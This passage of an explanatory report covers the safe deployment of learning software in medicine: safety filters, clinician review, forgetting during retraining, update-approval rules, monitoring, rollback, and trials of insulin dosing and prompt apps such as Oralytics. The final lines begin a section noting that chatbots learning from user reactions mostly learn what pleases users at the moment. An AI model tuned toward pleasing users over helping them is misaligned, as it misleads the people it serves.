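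Yun and colleagues measured this dependence in the drone task. When they removed the filter after training, the share of safe flights fell from 100% to zero. This case is extreme because the reward encouraged the drone to follow a loop that passed through the ceiling. Adding the filter only after training kept every flight safe but made the tracking errors 41% to 45% larger than training with it. If a manufacturer moved a policy trained with a filter to a new pump and left out the filter, good results from the old pump would not show the danger.

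### A clinician as the filter

Hospitals can also have a clinician act as the filter, accepting or rejecting each treatment the software recommends. Reviewing every decision takes time, so in some designs a person reviews only the decisions the software is uncertain about.

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, built a prototype of this kind. Five neural networks estimate the value of each treatment, and the software measures how much they disagree:

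$$\tilde u(s) = \tanh\left(\max_a \frac{\sigma_a(s)}{|\mu_a(s)|+\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates for treatment $a$, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by zero. The software refers a case to an expert when the result exceeds 0.2. If the least certain treatment has a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.10 and a standard deviation of 3 gives 0.29, so the software refers only the second case. The rule misses any error that all five networks share. It can also refer cases needlessly when a treatment's estimated value is close to zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies small disagreements.

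In Qin and colleagues' system, a separate safety gate checks vital signs, dose limits and drug conflicts before the software applies any treatment. If blood oxygen is very low, the gate requires a conservative treatment and a call to the expert. The gate uses fixed ranges, which Qin and colleagues list as a limitation.

All the results come from simulation, with one program generating the patients and another standing in for the expert. Partway through the test, the researchers raised the age of new patients by about 22 years to imitate a change in the population. The software referred 13% of cases, compared with 14% to 21% for four other algorithms. Every algorithm scored 100% on safety, so the test can't show that the uncertainty rule prevented harm. The safety score also measures only how often recommendations passed the gate.

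A 13% referral rate would mean about 63 requests a day on the hypothetical ward described earlier, where 480 decisions are made daily. The prototype also collects uncertain cases and sends the expert a varied selection once it has enough. The expert's answers can improve later recommendations, but they may come too late for the patients in those cases.

Rim (2026), in *SAFE_DTx*, proposes a design for therapy apps in which rules written by medical experts remove unsafe options before the software picks one. If its confidence is low, the app flags the patient for review and, without waiting for an answer, switches to the lowest-risk clinically validated treatment. In a simulation of 100 virtual patients with depression, the design never crossed a safety threshold, while a policy with no safety rules caused adverse events in more than half of the runs. Rim calls these results strictly illustrative,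 and no clinician took part in the simulation.

Evidence from clinicians suggests that human approval is an unreliable way to block unsafe actions. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, since prescribing systems produce a lot of irrelevant alerts, but a clinician who dismisses alerts all day can easily dismiss one that matters.

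Clinicians can also trust software too much. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the share fell from 80% to 20%. Reviewers might do better if they recorded a decision before seeing the software's recommendation, though that takes about as much work as deciding without it.

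## What keeps a policy safe through changing conditions and repeated updates?

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SAFEADAPT* that a shield can block every dangerous action while the policy behind it forgets how to act safely. A policy can also get slightly worse with each update, and its effect on patients can distort the records that people would use to notice the decline.

### How new learning overwrites old

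Suppose a patient takes steroids for two weeks. Steroids raise glucose, so a 70-gram breakfast that needed 7 units of insulin now needs 10.5. The calculator knows about the steroids and works out the dose as

$$\text{dose} = w \times \text{grams of carbohydrate} + b \times s$$

where $s$ is 1 on steroid days and 0 on other days. At first $w$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0. Ideally, the software would raise $b$ to 3.5 and leave $w$ alone. But gradient descent, the usual learning method, changes each number in proportion to the input it multiplies, and here the inputs are 70 and 1. Trained on these breakfasts, $w$ rises to about 0.15 and $b$ hardly moves. When the steroids stop, the calculator gives 10.5 units for a breakfast that needs 7. Measuring carbohydrate in hundreds of grams would spread the change more evenly, but the ordinary dose would still end up more than a unit too high.

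A neural network has thousands or millions of such shared numbers, called parameters. Researchers call the loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most before:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the new task} + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of parameter $i$, $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old policy's choices depended on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

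### A boundary around the safe parameters

Anisimov and colleagues replace the penalty with a firm boundary. Their method, SafeAdapt, has three steps:

1. List every state in which some action could lead straight to danger, along with the actions that are safe there.
2. Find a range for each parameter such that every policy within those ranges prefers a safe action in every listed state.
3. Train on the new task, and after each update move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

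In the insulin example, keeping $w$ between 0.095 and 0.105 would hold the ordinary breakfast dose between 6.65 and 7.35 units. The software could still change $b$ freely, because $b$ has no effect on ordinary days.

In step 2, SafeAdapt calculates the lowest total probability that any policy within the ranges could give the safe actions. If a state has two safe actions, that total must exceed two-thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one-third, and the unsafe actions together have less than one-third, so the most probable action is safe.

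One test used Frozen Lake, a game on a four-by-four grid in which the software has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The researchers trained a policy on one grid, then moved the holes and trained it again. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| | Old grid: safe choices in risky squares | Old grid: journeys without a fall | Old grid: reward | New grid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
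| Original policy | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |

After ordinary retraining, the agent chose correctly in 88% of the risky squares but still fell on nine journeys out of ten, because one wrong choice on its usual route is enough to make it fall. In the other test, Poisoned Apple, policies updated with ordinary retraining or EWC also lost some safe choices, but only in situations they never reached. SafeAdapt's boundary kept every safe choice there but did not preserve skill on the old task, where reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with ordinary retraining.

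The certificate also doesn't guarantee safety on the new task, so the software may fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. It applies only to a policy that always takes its most probable action, which excludes random exploration. The list in step 1 must be complete, which is possible for a small grid but not for a patient. The list also accounts for only one step ahead, so an action that makes harm unavoidable several steps later would pass. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the list from a shield, which could fix this last problem.

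### Robots that lose their legs

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested longer series of changes. Two simulated robots, a "cheetah" and an "ant", had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and every million time steps they lost or regained legs. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug.

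The researchers compared eight algorithms. CPO, the constrained method described earlier, kept the cheetah's violations low but forgot a lot, losing 59% of the reward it had gained on a task by the time that task came round again, compared with 24% for an ordinary algorithm. EWC alone did little to limit violations. The researchers' own Safe EWC, which combines EWC with a fixed penalty on cost, did best on the ant, with an average total cost of 312, compared with 801 to 1,010 for the three safe algorithms without EWC and 9,181 for the ordinary algorithm. On the cheetah, Safe EWC's advantage over CPO was too small to be convincing from five runs.

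The tasks with the mug were harder. Safe EWC violated the rule about the mug about a third as much as CPO, but it completed only 14% of the tasks, against 85% for CPO. CPO's violations jumped both times the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule stayed the same. Safe EWC's did not, perhaps because an arm that rarely finishes a task also rarely goes near the mug. All of these changes were abrupt, and Coursey and colleagues assumed that the software received a signal when each one happened, but a patient who slowly becomes more sensitive to insulin gives no such signal.

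*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, a method that adjusts safety limits as conditions change. It estimates current conditions and predicts the next ones. For example, when a simulated car is merging onto a motorway, LILAC+ requires larger gaps if it predicts heavier traffic. It tightens the limits further if it predicts that conditions will change faster than the software has adapted in the past. It also limits the total amount of unsafe behavior and divides what remains of that allowance over the remaining steps, allowing less per step when the predicted risk is high.

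Under strong changes in traffic, a policy with no limits averaged 165 time steps with a violation per run. Fixed limits reduced that to 4.8 and LILAC+ to 1.6, so most of the improvement came from having limits at all. LILAC+ earned 8% less reward than the policy with fixed limits. Its average clearance from other cars was slightly smaller, so it did not reduce violations simply by keeping further away. But its detector read the traffic conditions from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the limits may be wrong if it infers them incorrectly. The experiment therefore supports adjusting limits to known conditions, but it did not test whether a car can detect those conditions.

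### How acceptable updates add up

Even in stable conditions, a policy can get worse through updates that all pass their tests. If each new version can pass while being one point worse than the last, the policy can lose ten points over ten updates. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug may only need to be not much worse than the last one approved.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated updates to software that sorts patients into sick and healthy. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software labels sick, and specificity, the share of healthy people it labels healthy. An update was acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

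In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and successive updates alternated which measure got worse. Every two successive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update with the latest approved version let through about nine updates, and both measures fell from 79% to 72%. With a rule that compared each update with the original version, they ended at 78%.

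Comparing every update with the original policy limits the total loss but doesn't protect improvements. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The original policy scored 70% on both measures. The rule that compared updates only with the original approved about 42 of them and ended at 75%, because a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the original. The rule that compared updates with the latest version ended at 80%.

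The rules Feng and colleagues propose require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The software tests the update against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure. A bad update can get through only by passing a comparison it should fail, so each comparison can use the full allowance for error.

The software still has to divide that allowance among updates. With a 5% error rate per test, 15 bad proposals would produce an average of 0.75 bad approvals. The first of the two rules caps the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, which leaves about 1.3% for each proposal if the software divides it evenly. The allowance used on old tests becomes available again as they drop out of the window. The second rule also increases the allowance when a new version proves better than the previous best.

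Both rules prevented bio-creep in these simulations, but their caution was a disadvantage when the updates were good. In a simulation where the developer retrained on more and more data, the first rule reached a sensitivity of 95%, almost the same as approving every update. It got there more slowly, so its average sensitivity over the whole run was 83%, compared with 92% for approving every update. Without any updates, sensitivity stayed at 57%.

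The rules don't protect a system indefinitely. Over 200 rounds, a cap of 0.2 per window still allows nearly three bad approvals on average. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. The guarantees also assume stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) starts from that limit. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, the first rule ended at 63% on both measures, while the original version would have scored 77% if left unchanged. Averaged over the run, the gap was only about two points.

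These rules are for software that makes predictions. An old prediction model is easy to run on today's patients so that its answers can be compared. An old dosing policy is harder to use as a reference, because its makers need either off-policy evaluation or a group of patients who stay on the original. If changing conditions have made the original worse too, the standard of "no worse than the original" drops with it, so the makers also need a fixed limit on harm.

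### Noticing a change in time

Someone has to watch the results between updates. Suppose a manufacturer tracks the average time per day that a large group of patients spends with low glucose. The weekly figure normally averages 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Then the true average rises to 22 minutes.

A control chart plots each week's figure and raises an alarm when it crosses a line. A high line gives few false alarms but takes a long time to reveal a small rise. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does better by adding up small excesses:

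$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 21)$$

where $x_t$ is the figure for week $t$. The chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes 10. While the true average is 20, the sum keeps falling back towards zero. At 22 it grows by about a minute a week.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| One week above 26 minutes | 14 years | 44 weeks |
| One week above 24 minutes | 44 weeks | 6 weeks |
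| Cumulative sum above 10 | 18 years | 10 weeks |

These figures assume that weekly results are independent and follow a bell curve. If 200 clinics each run a chart that gives one false alarm every 18 years, there will be about 11 false alarms a year in total. People who investigate a lot of false alarms may start to ignore alarms, like the clinicians who override drug alerts.

Repeating an ordinary 5% test on each week's new data would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests avoid this by spreading a single 5% allowance for false alarms over all the planned checks. Feng and colleagues use tests of this kind to evaluate a proposed update on evidence collected over several rounds.

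### When treatment changes the data

A monitoring chart can also give a misleading alarm because the software is working. Suppose a hospital alert flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would collapse without help. Nurses respond and prevent 45 of the collapses. Only 15 of the flagged patients collapse, so the alert appears to be right 15% of the time instead of 60%. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it will rate such patients as low risk and stop flagging them, and 60 of the next 100 will collapse.

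The opposite case is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with better predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

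Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20% of the fast-growing group survive. Under the new rule, the fast-growing group goes without radiotherapy, and overall survival falls from 50% to 40%. Yet the model seems to improve, because the rule has widened the survival gap between the groups. Its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC is the chance that a random survivor had a better prediction than a random patient who died, counting ties as half.

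Retraining makes this worse. The new model predicts a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which seems to justify leaving them untreated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar loop with ECMO, the treatment in the newborn trials discussed earlier. If a model excludes stem-cell transplant patients from ECMO because few of them survive, their survival may fall further, and nobody will notice if better machines could now save them.

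Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that harmful models with a good AUC can arise even in a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. In their simulations, this happened without extreme treatment effects. They also examined calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk have the event. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, acting on it made no difference to outcomes. The proofs show that a rise or fall in accuracy isn't enough to tell whether patients are better off. They don't show how common harmful models with a good AUC are, because real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one.

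Monitoring has to include treatments and patients' outcomes. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead if other things changed at the same time, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial in which randomly chosen caregivers get the model and others don't. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight, when retraining, to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

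### Going back to an old version

Restoring the previous version after a bad update, called rolling back, requires the old parameters, the code that prepares the inputs, the settings of any shield and the settings learned for each patient. The restored version must also receive the current state, such as how much insulin is still acting, or it may give a second dose on top of the first. A log of which version made each decision, and with what probability, lets the team find the patients affected. It also helps them remove faulty records, which could otherwise produce the same bad update again.

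An old version may no longer be safe in current conditions. SafeAdapt's original policies were perfectly safe on the tasks they had learned. On the changed Frozen Lake grid, the original policy never reached the goal. On the changed Poisoned Apple grid, it completed the task but scored −0.04, compared with 0.96 for SafeAdapt. Picking up one poisoned apple would account for the difference. If a dose calculator lowered its doses after a patient took up running, restoring the earlier version would bring back doses that are now too large.

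Rolling back can also remove something that was working. If the hospital withdraws its alert because the accuracy seems to have dropped to 15%, the 45 collapses that nurses were preventing will happen. There may be even more collapses than before the alert existed if nurses have come to rely on it and check patients less often.

A team can prepare for a rollback by running the old version silently alongside the new one and comparing their recommendations for current patients. If the two disagree widely, rolling back would be a major change in treatment, and a simpler fallback may be safer, such as the standard insulin formula with settings a clinician has recently checked. But the comparison shows only what the old version would recommend. If patients have changed since that version was last used, nobody will know how they respond to its doses until it is used again.

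## What has happened when these systems were used with patients?

Most results so far come from simulations or old records. What each study with real patients can show depends on whether the system affected anyone's care and whether its policy changed during the study.

Doctors in Shanghai have given hospital patients insulin doses recommended by two systems, RL-DITR and iNCDSS. While people were using them, three phone apps have learned when to send prompts: HeartSteps for walking, Oralytics for toothbrushing and MiWaves for reducing cannabis use. The 2025 OVISS study evaluated a learned rule for giving vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, only on the records of past patients.

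| System | Decision | Did it affect care? | Did the policy change during the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVISS | Vasopressin | No | No |
| RL-DITR | Insulin dose | Yes, if a doctor approved | Apparently not |
| iNCDSS | Insulin dose | Yes, if a doctor approved | Apparently not |
| HeartSteps, first deployment | Walking prompt | Yes | No |
| HeartSteps, later deployments | Walking prompt | Yes | Yes |
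| Oralytics | Toothbrushing prompt | Yes | Yes, every week |
| MiWaves | Prompt about cannabis use | Yes | Yes, every day |

The systems that set drug doses apparently didn't learn from the patients they treated, and those that did learn only sent prompts. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier uses of online learning to help people exercise, lose weight, take their medication, manage pain and stop smoking. In these too, the software chose messages or support, not drug doses. The iLet insulin system is an exception because it adapts its doses to each user.

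### Insulin doses that a doctor had to approve

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. One part of RL-DITR predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The policy learned from these predictions, so it could try out doses without giving them to anyone. Training also penalised the policy for departing from the doses that doctors had given. The reward gave every glucose reading below 70 mg/dL the same lowest score.

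Before the trial, Wang and colleagues compared the software's doses with those chosen by a panel of three specialists. The software's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. In another stage, doctors at the bedside reviewed 40 of the software's plans twice, at least two weeks apart. They adopted 77.5% of the plans the second time, clearly more than the first. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, which could happen even if the doses were no better.

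Sixteen patients then took part in a trial for up to five days each. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Between the first and last day, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). Time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below it barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

The trial had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the software. The patients were in hospital specifically to bring their glucose down, and they ate standard meals. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients to recruit, they assumed that doctors adjusting insulin in the usual way would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, from about 11, which is exactly how much it fell in the trial. Doctors also rejected about one recommendation in ten. If those included the most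 dangerous doses, the rejections partly explain the lack of severe lows.

A randomised trial of iNCDSS gives better evidence because it had a control group. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomly divided 149 inpatients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes into two groups for five days. One group received doses that iNCDSS recommended and a doctor confirmed. Specialists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses for the other group.

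Patients in the iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Ying and colleagues set out to show only that iNCDSS was not worse by more than 6 points, or 86 minutes a day, and they did, because the lower end of the interval is above −6. The interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the software was better.

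The 6-point margin applied only to time in range. For time between 54 and 70 mg/dL, the interval for the difference ran from 1.3 points less with iNCDSS to 1.8 points more, so the software could be causing up to 26 extra minutes a day of mildly low glucose. No patient in either group fell below 40 mg/dL, but with only 75 patients on iNCDSS, the true rate of severe lows could still be up to about 4% of patients over five days. For RL-DITR, with 16 patients, it could be up to about 17%.

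Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations from iNCDSS. They may have agreed with nearly all of them or stopped checking closely. To find out which, a trial would need to include some deliberately wrong recommendations, like those in the mammogram study described earlier.

Based on how iNCDSS has been described, its trial shouldn't count as evidence for reinforcement learning. Ying and colleagues describe the system only as machine learning, never mention reinforcement learning, and cite a paper other than the RL-DITR one for its development. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) also call it "machine learning-driven" in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. The trial is easy to mistake for a larger test of RL-DITR because both systems were developed partly at Zhongshan Hospital and the papers share several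 authors.

Rodrigues and colleagues searched for every randomised trial of AI-assisted insulin management up to July 2026 and found seven, all published since 2020. They define AI broadly, including software that looks up similar past cases as well as neural networks, so the review can't establish whether learning during use is safe. In one of the trials, six participants used an insulin system at home for a week. The system replaced an existing dosing algorithm with a much smaller neural network, which gave almost identical doses.

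The review concludes that these systems appear safe and control glucose about as well as conventional care, but notes that the trials were small and short. Its conclusion about safety is too strong for rare harms such as severe hypoglycaemia. None of the trials found an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but trials this small would probably have missed one.

### How Oralytics decided when to send a prompt

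Oralytics is a phone app and an electric toothbrush with sensors, for people at risk of dental disease. It learned from its participants. Trella and colleagues tried an early version on 10 people, then ran the main trial from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. A fault spoiled the stored data for seven of them, leaving 72 to analyse.

Twice a day for 70 days, shortly before a participant's usual brushing time, the software decided whether to send a prompt, for a total of 140 decisions per person. A prompt might give feedback on recent brushing, or tell the participant that they had won a small gift for themselves or a charity. For each decision, the software took into account the time of day, recent brushing, how many prompts the person had received over the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before.

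The reward was the number of seconds of good brushing, minus a penalty for prompting someone who had already received many prompts. The penalty represents the risk that people start to ignore prompts, and it lets a bandit algorithm partly account for later effects. The HeartSteps designers did something similar by adding an estimate of future benefit.

Oralytics chose whether to send a prompt using a version of Thompson sampling, which takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Suppose the software estimates that a prompt in a certain situation adds 5 seconds of brushing, and the uncertainty in that estimate has a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The probability that the prompt helps is then 69%, so the software sends one 69% of the time. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 2.5 seconds and the estimate stays at 5, the probability rises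 to 98%. The software therefore explores less as the uncertainty falls.

Ordinary Thompson sampling has two drawbacks in a trial. Its probabilities can get so close to 0 or 1 that the data no longer show what the other action would have done. It can also give very different policies from similar data. If prompts make almost no difference, chance might lead the software to send them nearly always in one trial and hardly ever in an identical repeat. Trella and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of a prompt as

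$$\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\Delta)\big], \qquad \rho(x) = L_{\min} + \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{(1+c\,e^{-bx})^{k}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the uncertain benefit of the prompt, and $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the shape of a smooth curve. In ordinary Thompson sampling, $\rho$ jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the benefit is positive. Here it rises gradually, and the probability always stays between $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$.

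These limits have a downside for participants. If the limits were 20% and 80%, for example, someone for whom prompts never worked would still get about 28 useless ones over the 140 decisions. Few people would object to that when the prompts are about toothbrushing.

### A fixed procedure and a shared policy

The US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, requires researchers to register a trial's design in advance. Changing the algorithm halfway through would make it hard for other scientists to know what the trial had tested or to repeat it. The Oralytics team therefore fixed the learning procedure before the trial and left it unchanged throughout. The policy still changed every Sunday, when the software updated it with everyone's data, so the trial tested the procedure rather than any particular policy.

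At each update, the software pooled the data from all participants and learned one policy for everyone. Each person's brushing time varied widely from one session to the next, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, and the toothbrush recorded no brushing at nearly half of the decision times. If half of a person's 140 decisions led to prompts, the estimated effect of a prompt for that person would have a margin of error of about 21 seconds, even at the end of the trial. With data from 72 people, the margin for the average effect would be roughly 2.4 seconds.

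A policy that works on average can be wrong for some individuals. Suppose that in one situation prompts make 60 people brush 6 seconds longer but irritate the other 12, who then brush 6 seconds less. The average effect is a gain of 4 seconds, so a pooled policy will learn to prompt all 72. It can treat the 12 differently only if something in the state distinguishes them.

Trella and colleagues checked the decision to pool by rerunning the trial 500 times with simulated participants, each modelled on a real one. Brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 with a separate policy for each person. They concluded that pooling was worthwhile, but a difference of 0.3 seconds hardly matters for dental health. At the 25th percentile of participants, ranked by average brushing, the two methods were practically equal. The simulation also couldn't show pooling harming anyone in the way I have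 just described, because the researchers built it so that a prompt could never reduce brushing.

The apps handled this problem differently. The later versions of HeartSteps learned separately for each participant. MiWaves used a random effects model, a compromise in which each person's estimates start from the group's and move away as that person's data accumulate.

### Did the software really learn?

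When an algorithm chooses its own data, ordinary averages can mislead. Suppose that each prompt has a 50% chance of being followed by brushing. The software sends one prompt. If brushing doesn't follow, it sends no more, and if brushing does follow, it sends one more. The recorded success rate is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time, and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, below the true rate of 50%, because after a first failure the software collects no more data that could correct the estimate.

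Limiting the probabilities makes it possible to correct this bias. If the software tries again 20% of the time after a failure and 80% of the time after a success, an analyst can count each second try after a failure five times and each one after a success 1.25 times. The weighted average of the second tries is then correct on average over many repetitions. This is importance sampling again, and it works only if the software logged the probability behind every decision. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, also saved the raw sensor data, the random seeds and each version of the code so they could reconstruct the decisions later.

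When the software pools data across participants, it sends more prompts to later participants if prompts happen to work well for early ones. The participants' data are therefore not independent of one another, although many standard statistical tests assume they are.

The Oralytics team used resampling to check whether apparent learning was real. They picked 16 situations and simulated the whole trial 500 times for each, assuming that prompts had no effect in that situation. They then compared the software's estimates of the prompts' benefit over the course of the real trial with its estimates in the simulations. If the real estimates looked like the simulated ones, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

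The evidence that prompts helped seemed real in one situation. It was evening, and the participant had brushed for only about 28 seconds on average over the past week, had received prompts at 20% of the decision times, and had not opened the app the day before. The software also seemed to have learned that prompts did not help in the morning for people who already brushed for about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time, and had opened the app.

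In a third situation, the resampling check exposed a false result. For poor brushers in the morning who had received prompts 45% of the time and hadn't opened the app, the software's estimated benefit of prompts rose through the trial, as if the software were learning. Simulated trials in which prompts had no effect produced very similar curves. Without the check, the researchers might have designed the next version around a benefit that didn't exist.

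The two results that held up go against the software's initial estimates. Those estimates gave prompts a large benefit, about 53 seconds of brushing, for people who had opened the app the day before, and none for those who hadn't. The situations differ in other ways too, so app use may not explain the difference. With 16 situations, one could also look convincing by chance.

Even if the algorithm learned where prompts work, people's teeth may not have improved. Every participant had the app, so we can't tell from the trial whether people brushed better with it than without it, or whether learning beat a fixed schedule of prompts. Trella and colleagues left the planned main analysis, on the effect of individual prompts, to later work. They planned to use the resampling results to redesign the algorithm for a second phase, a randomised controlled trial due to start in spring 2025.

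### What went wrong and what took over

Software that runs unattended for months will sometimes fail. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, describe how the Oralytics and MiWaves teams prepared for this. The teams sorted possible faults by severity. Red faults affect participants, for example by sending them far too many prompts, or make the data useless. Yellow faults stop the software from learning or personalising. Green faults need only a written record so that analysts can allow for them later. Red and yellow faults trigger an automatic email to the engineers, though in Oralytics staff checked for excessive prompts by hand.

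The Oralytics team also chose its fallbacks in advance, so that using one would not count as changing the trial. Every morning the software made a new 70-day schedule available to each participant's phone. The first day of the schedule used the current policy and data, and the rest of the first two weeks used the policy with some guessed inputs. After that, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had. If the software could not build a schedule, every prompt had a 50% chance of being sent. When data were missing or garbled, the software stored what it had but left those data out of the update.

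All the fallbacks came into use:

| Fault in Oralytics | How often | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning software went down | Two episodes of two days | 23, then 24 | Phones followed their last schedule |
| Software could not read its database | Three times | 1, 1, then 5 | Random prompts at 50% |
| Software could not get data from the app | Six days, then two days | 1 each time | Left the data out of updates |

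In one of the failures, the software couldn't get data because it sent too many requests as more people joined, a problem that a small pilot could easily miss. The engineers never found the cause of the database failures.

The fallbacks didn't catch every fault. Once, the program that passed schedules to the phones didn't wait long enough for the schedules to arrive and sent some participants blank ones. A blank schedule looks like a decision to send no prompts, so no fallback took over. Staff noticed on their dashboard that only a few people had prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the problem on the next working day. The team classed this as a green fault because the learning software had worked correctly, even though treatment had stopped for those participants. The published list of faults in the learning software also leaves out the fault that spoiled seven people's data, which did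 more damage to the research than any fault on the list.

MiWaves ran from March to May 2024 with 122 people aged 18 to 25, each of whom took part for 30 days. It decided twice a day whether to send a suggestion, such as a cannabis-free activity, and updated its policy daily. Its reward was based on engagement with the app and its suggestions, not on lower cannabis use, so the reward could be high for someone who used the app often but smoked as much as before.

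On the first day of MiWaves, the team removed some participants who had enrolled fraudulently, but nobody updated the learning software. Its participant list was then wrong, so some participants got decisions meant for somebody else. The engineers fixed this within a day. Later, the computer ran out of memory twice, which crashed the learning software and its database. The engineers added memory and an automatic warning, which went off once before the trial ended.

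### From prompts to drugs

These trials show that a learning algorithm can run for months under rules fixed in advance, and that researchers can afterwards distinguish some real learning from luck. The trials' lists of faults are probably most useful to people who build dosing systems, because most of the failures came from databases, memory limits and out-of-date lists of participants, not from reinforcement learning. An insulin system would have these problems too.

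The same failures would do more harm in an insulin system. A mix-up between participants, which in MiWaves meant that someone got an unhelpful message or missed a useful one, would give one patient another patient's dose. A day's wait for a repair is tolerable when the phone holds an old schedule of prompts, but repeating yesterday's insulin doses could be dangerous for someone who is eating less today. Choosing at random is a sensible fallback when neither option does much harm, but not when the choice is between 7 and 14 units of insulin.

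The harms also differ in how easily a small trial can detect them. A prompt mostly risks annoying people, and if it annoys 10% of them, a trial with 79 participants is almost certain to include some of them. If a dosing policy puts one patient in 1,000 into a coma, there is a 92% chance that a trial of that size would include no cases. Even detecting a doubling of severe hypoglycaemia from 0.5% to 1% of patients would take about 4,700 patients in each group.

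Trella and colleagues note in the paper on fidelity that when an algorithm gives a drug, researchers restrict its choices according to the participant's current state. For instance, a learning insulin calculator might be allowed to vary the standard dose by only 5%. This would be much safer for the patient than letting it choose any dose. But doses this close would have similar effects on glucose, so the calculator would need data from many more meals to identify the better one.

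## What happens when AI products learn from their users' reactions?

Oralytics could measure brushing directly, but companies rarely have such a clear measure of whether a chatbot or coding assistant has helped, so they use people's reactions instead. They record whether a programmer keeps an edit, whether a user complains, and whether someone clicks thumbs-up. These signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but they mostly show whether the user was pleased at the time.

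### From a key press to a reward

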